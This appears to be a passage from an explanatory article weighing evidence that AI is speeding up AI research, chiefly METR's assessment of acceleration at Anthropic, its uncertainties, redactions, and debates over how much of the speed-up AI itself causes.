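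Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's other reasons: OpenAI's data showed that AI could automate only short pieces of research, and there was no sign at the time that AI progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion by looking at spending. They found that progress had sped up but that each unit of it cost more than the last, and their model suggested that ideas in AI research were getting harder to find.

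### A faster pace at Anthropic

Newer evidence has weakened Naam's point about acceleration. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

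Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. It estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 times in a later system card, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's higher figure includes several internal models that Anthropic hasn't released. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace.

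The figure of 1.9 also depends on the method. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the benchmarks have clear answers, so AI may be improving more slowly at messier work.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its investigators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what was driving the speed-up could help other companies go faster too. He also said that many of METR's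 conclusions matched his own.

#### How much of it is due to AI

Tadepalli disputes METR's guess of 80 per cent. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments, and some of the acceleration comes from the extra computing. When he allowed for this, his estimate of AI's share fell below half. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball of OpenAI, mentions a similar objection, that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than the abilities of its models.

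The same formula casts doubt on employees' estimates of their own productivity. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. With no extra computing, that should make software progress nearly four times as fast, about twice the 1.9 times that METR found. Part of the difference may be timing, since employees had used the newest model for only a short time and METR's figure is an average over a year. They may well also have overestimated the benefit.

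These employees reported about twice the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, the reports would put the feedback above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the newer model scored less than about five ECI points higher, because five increases of 15 per cent double productivity. That would be a large change from 9 per cent, but the evidence comes from informal polls and interviews.

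A doubled pace doesn't by itself mean that r is above 1. Anthropic was adding computers and staff throughout the year, and self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without those additions. The clearest test would be to hold both constant for several months and see whether progress still sped up, but companies competing for customers are unlikely to do that voluntarily. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the models of an explosion cover a much longer period.

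Shortly before METR published its findings, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Hyperdimensional. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the company's early-warning threshold.

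#### Easy gains in AI research itself

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He thinks both fields reward "unlocking a ton of low-hanging fruit" through great persistence. That persistence comes from speed, so his argument applies even if AI reasons the way people do.

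The comparison works best for parts of AI research that a computer can check easily, such as making a kernel faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with this kind of work and less with the overall design of models, which is expensive to test. They also cite a model by Cunningham and Shetty in which AI working on its own soon runs out of easy optimizations. If most of Anthropic's acceleration came from such work, it could end when the easy improvements run out. If AI was also helping to choose better designs, the acceleration would be more likely to last. The published figures do not show which of these happened, though the redacted evidence may well do so.
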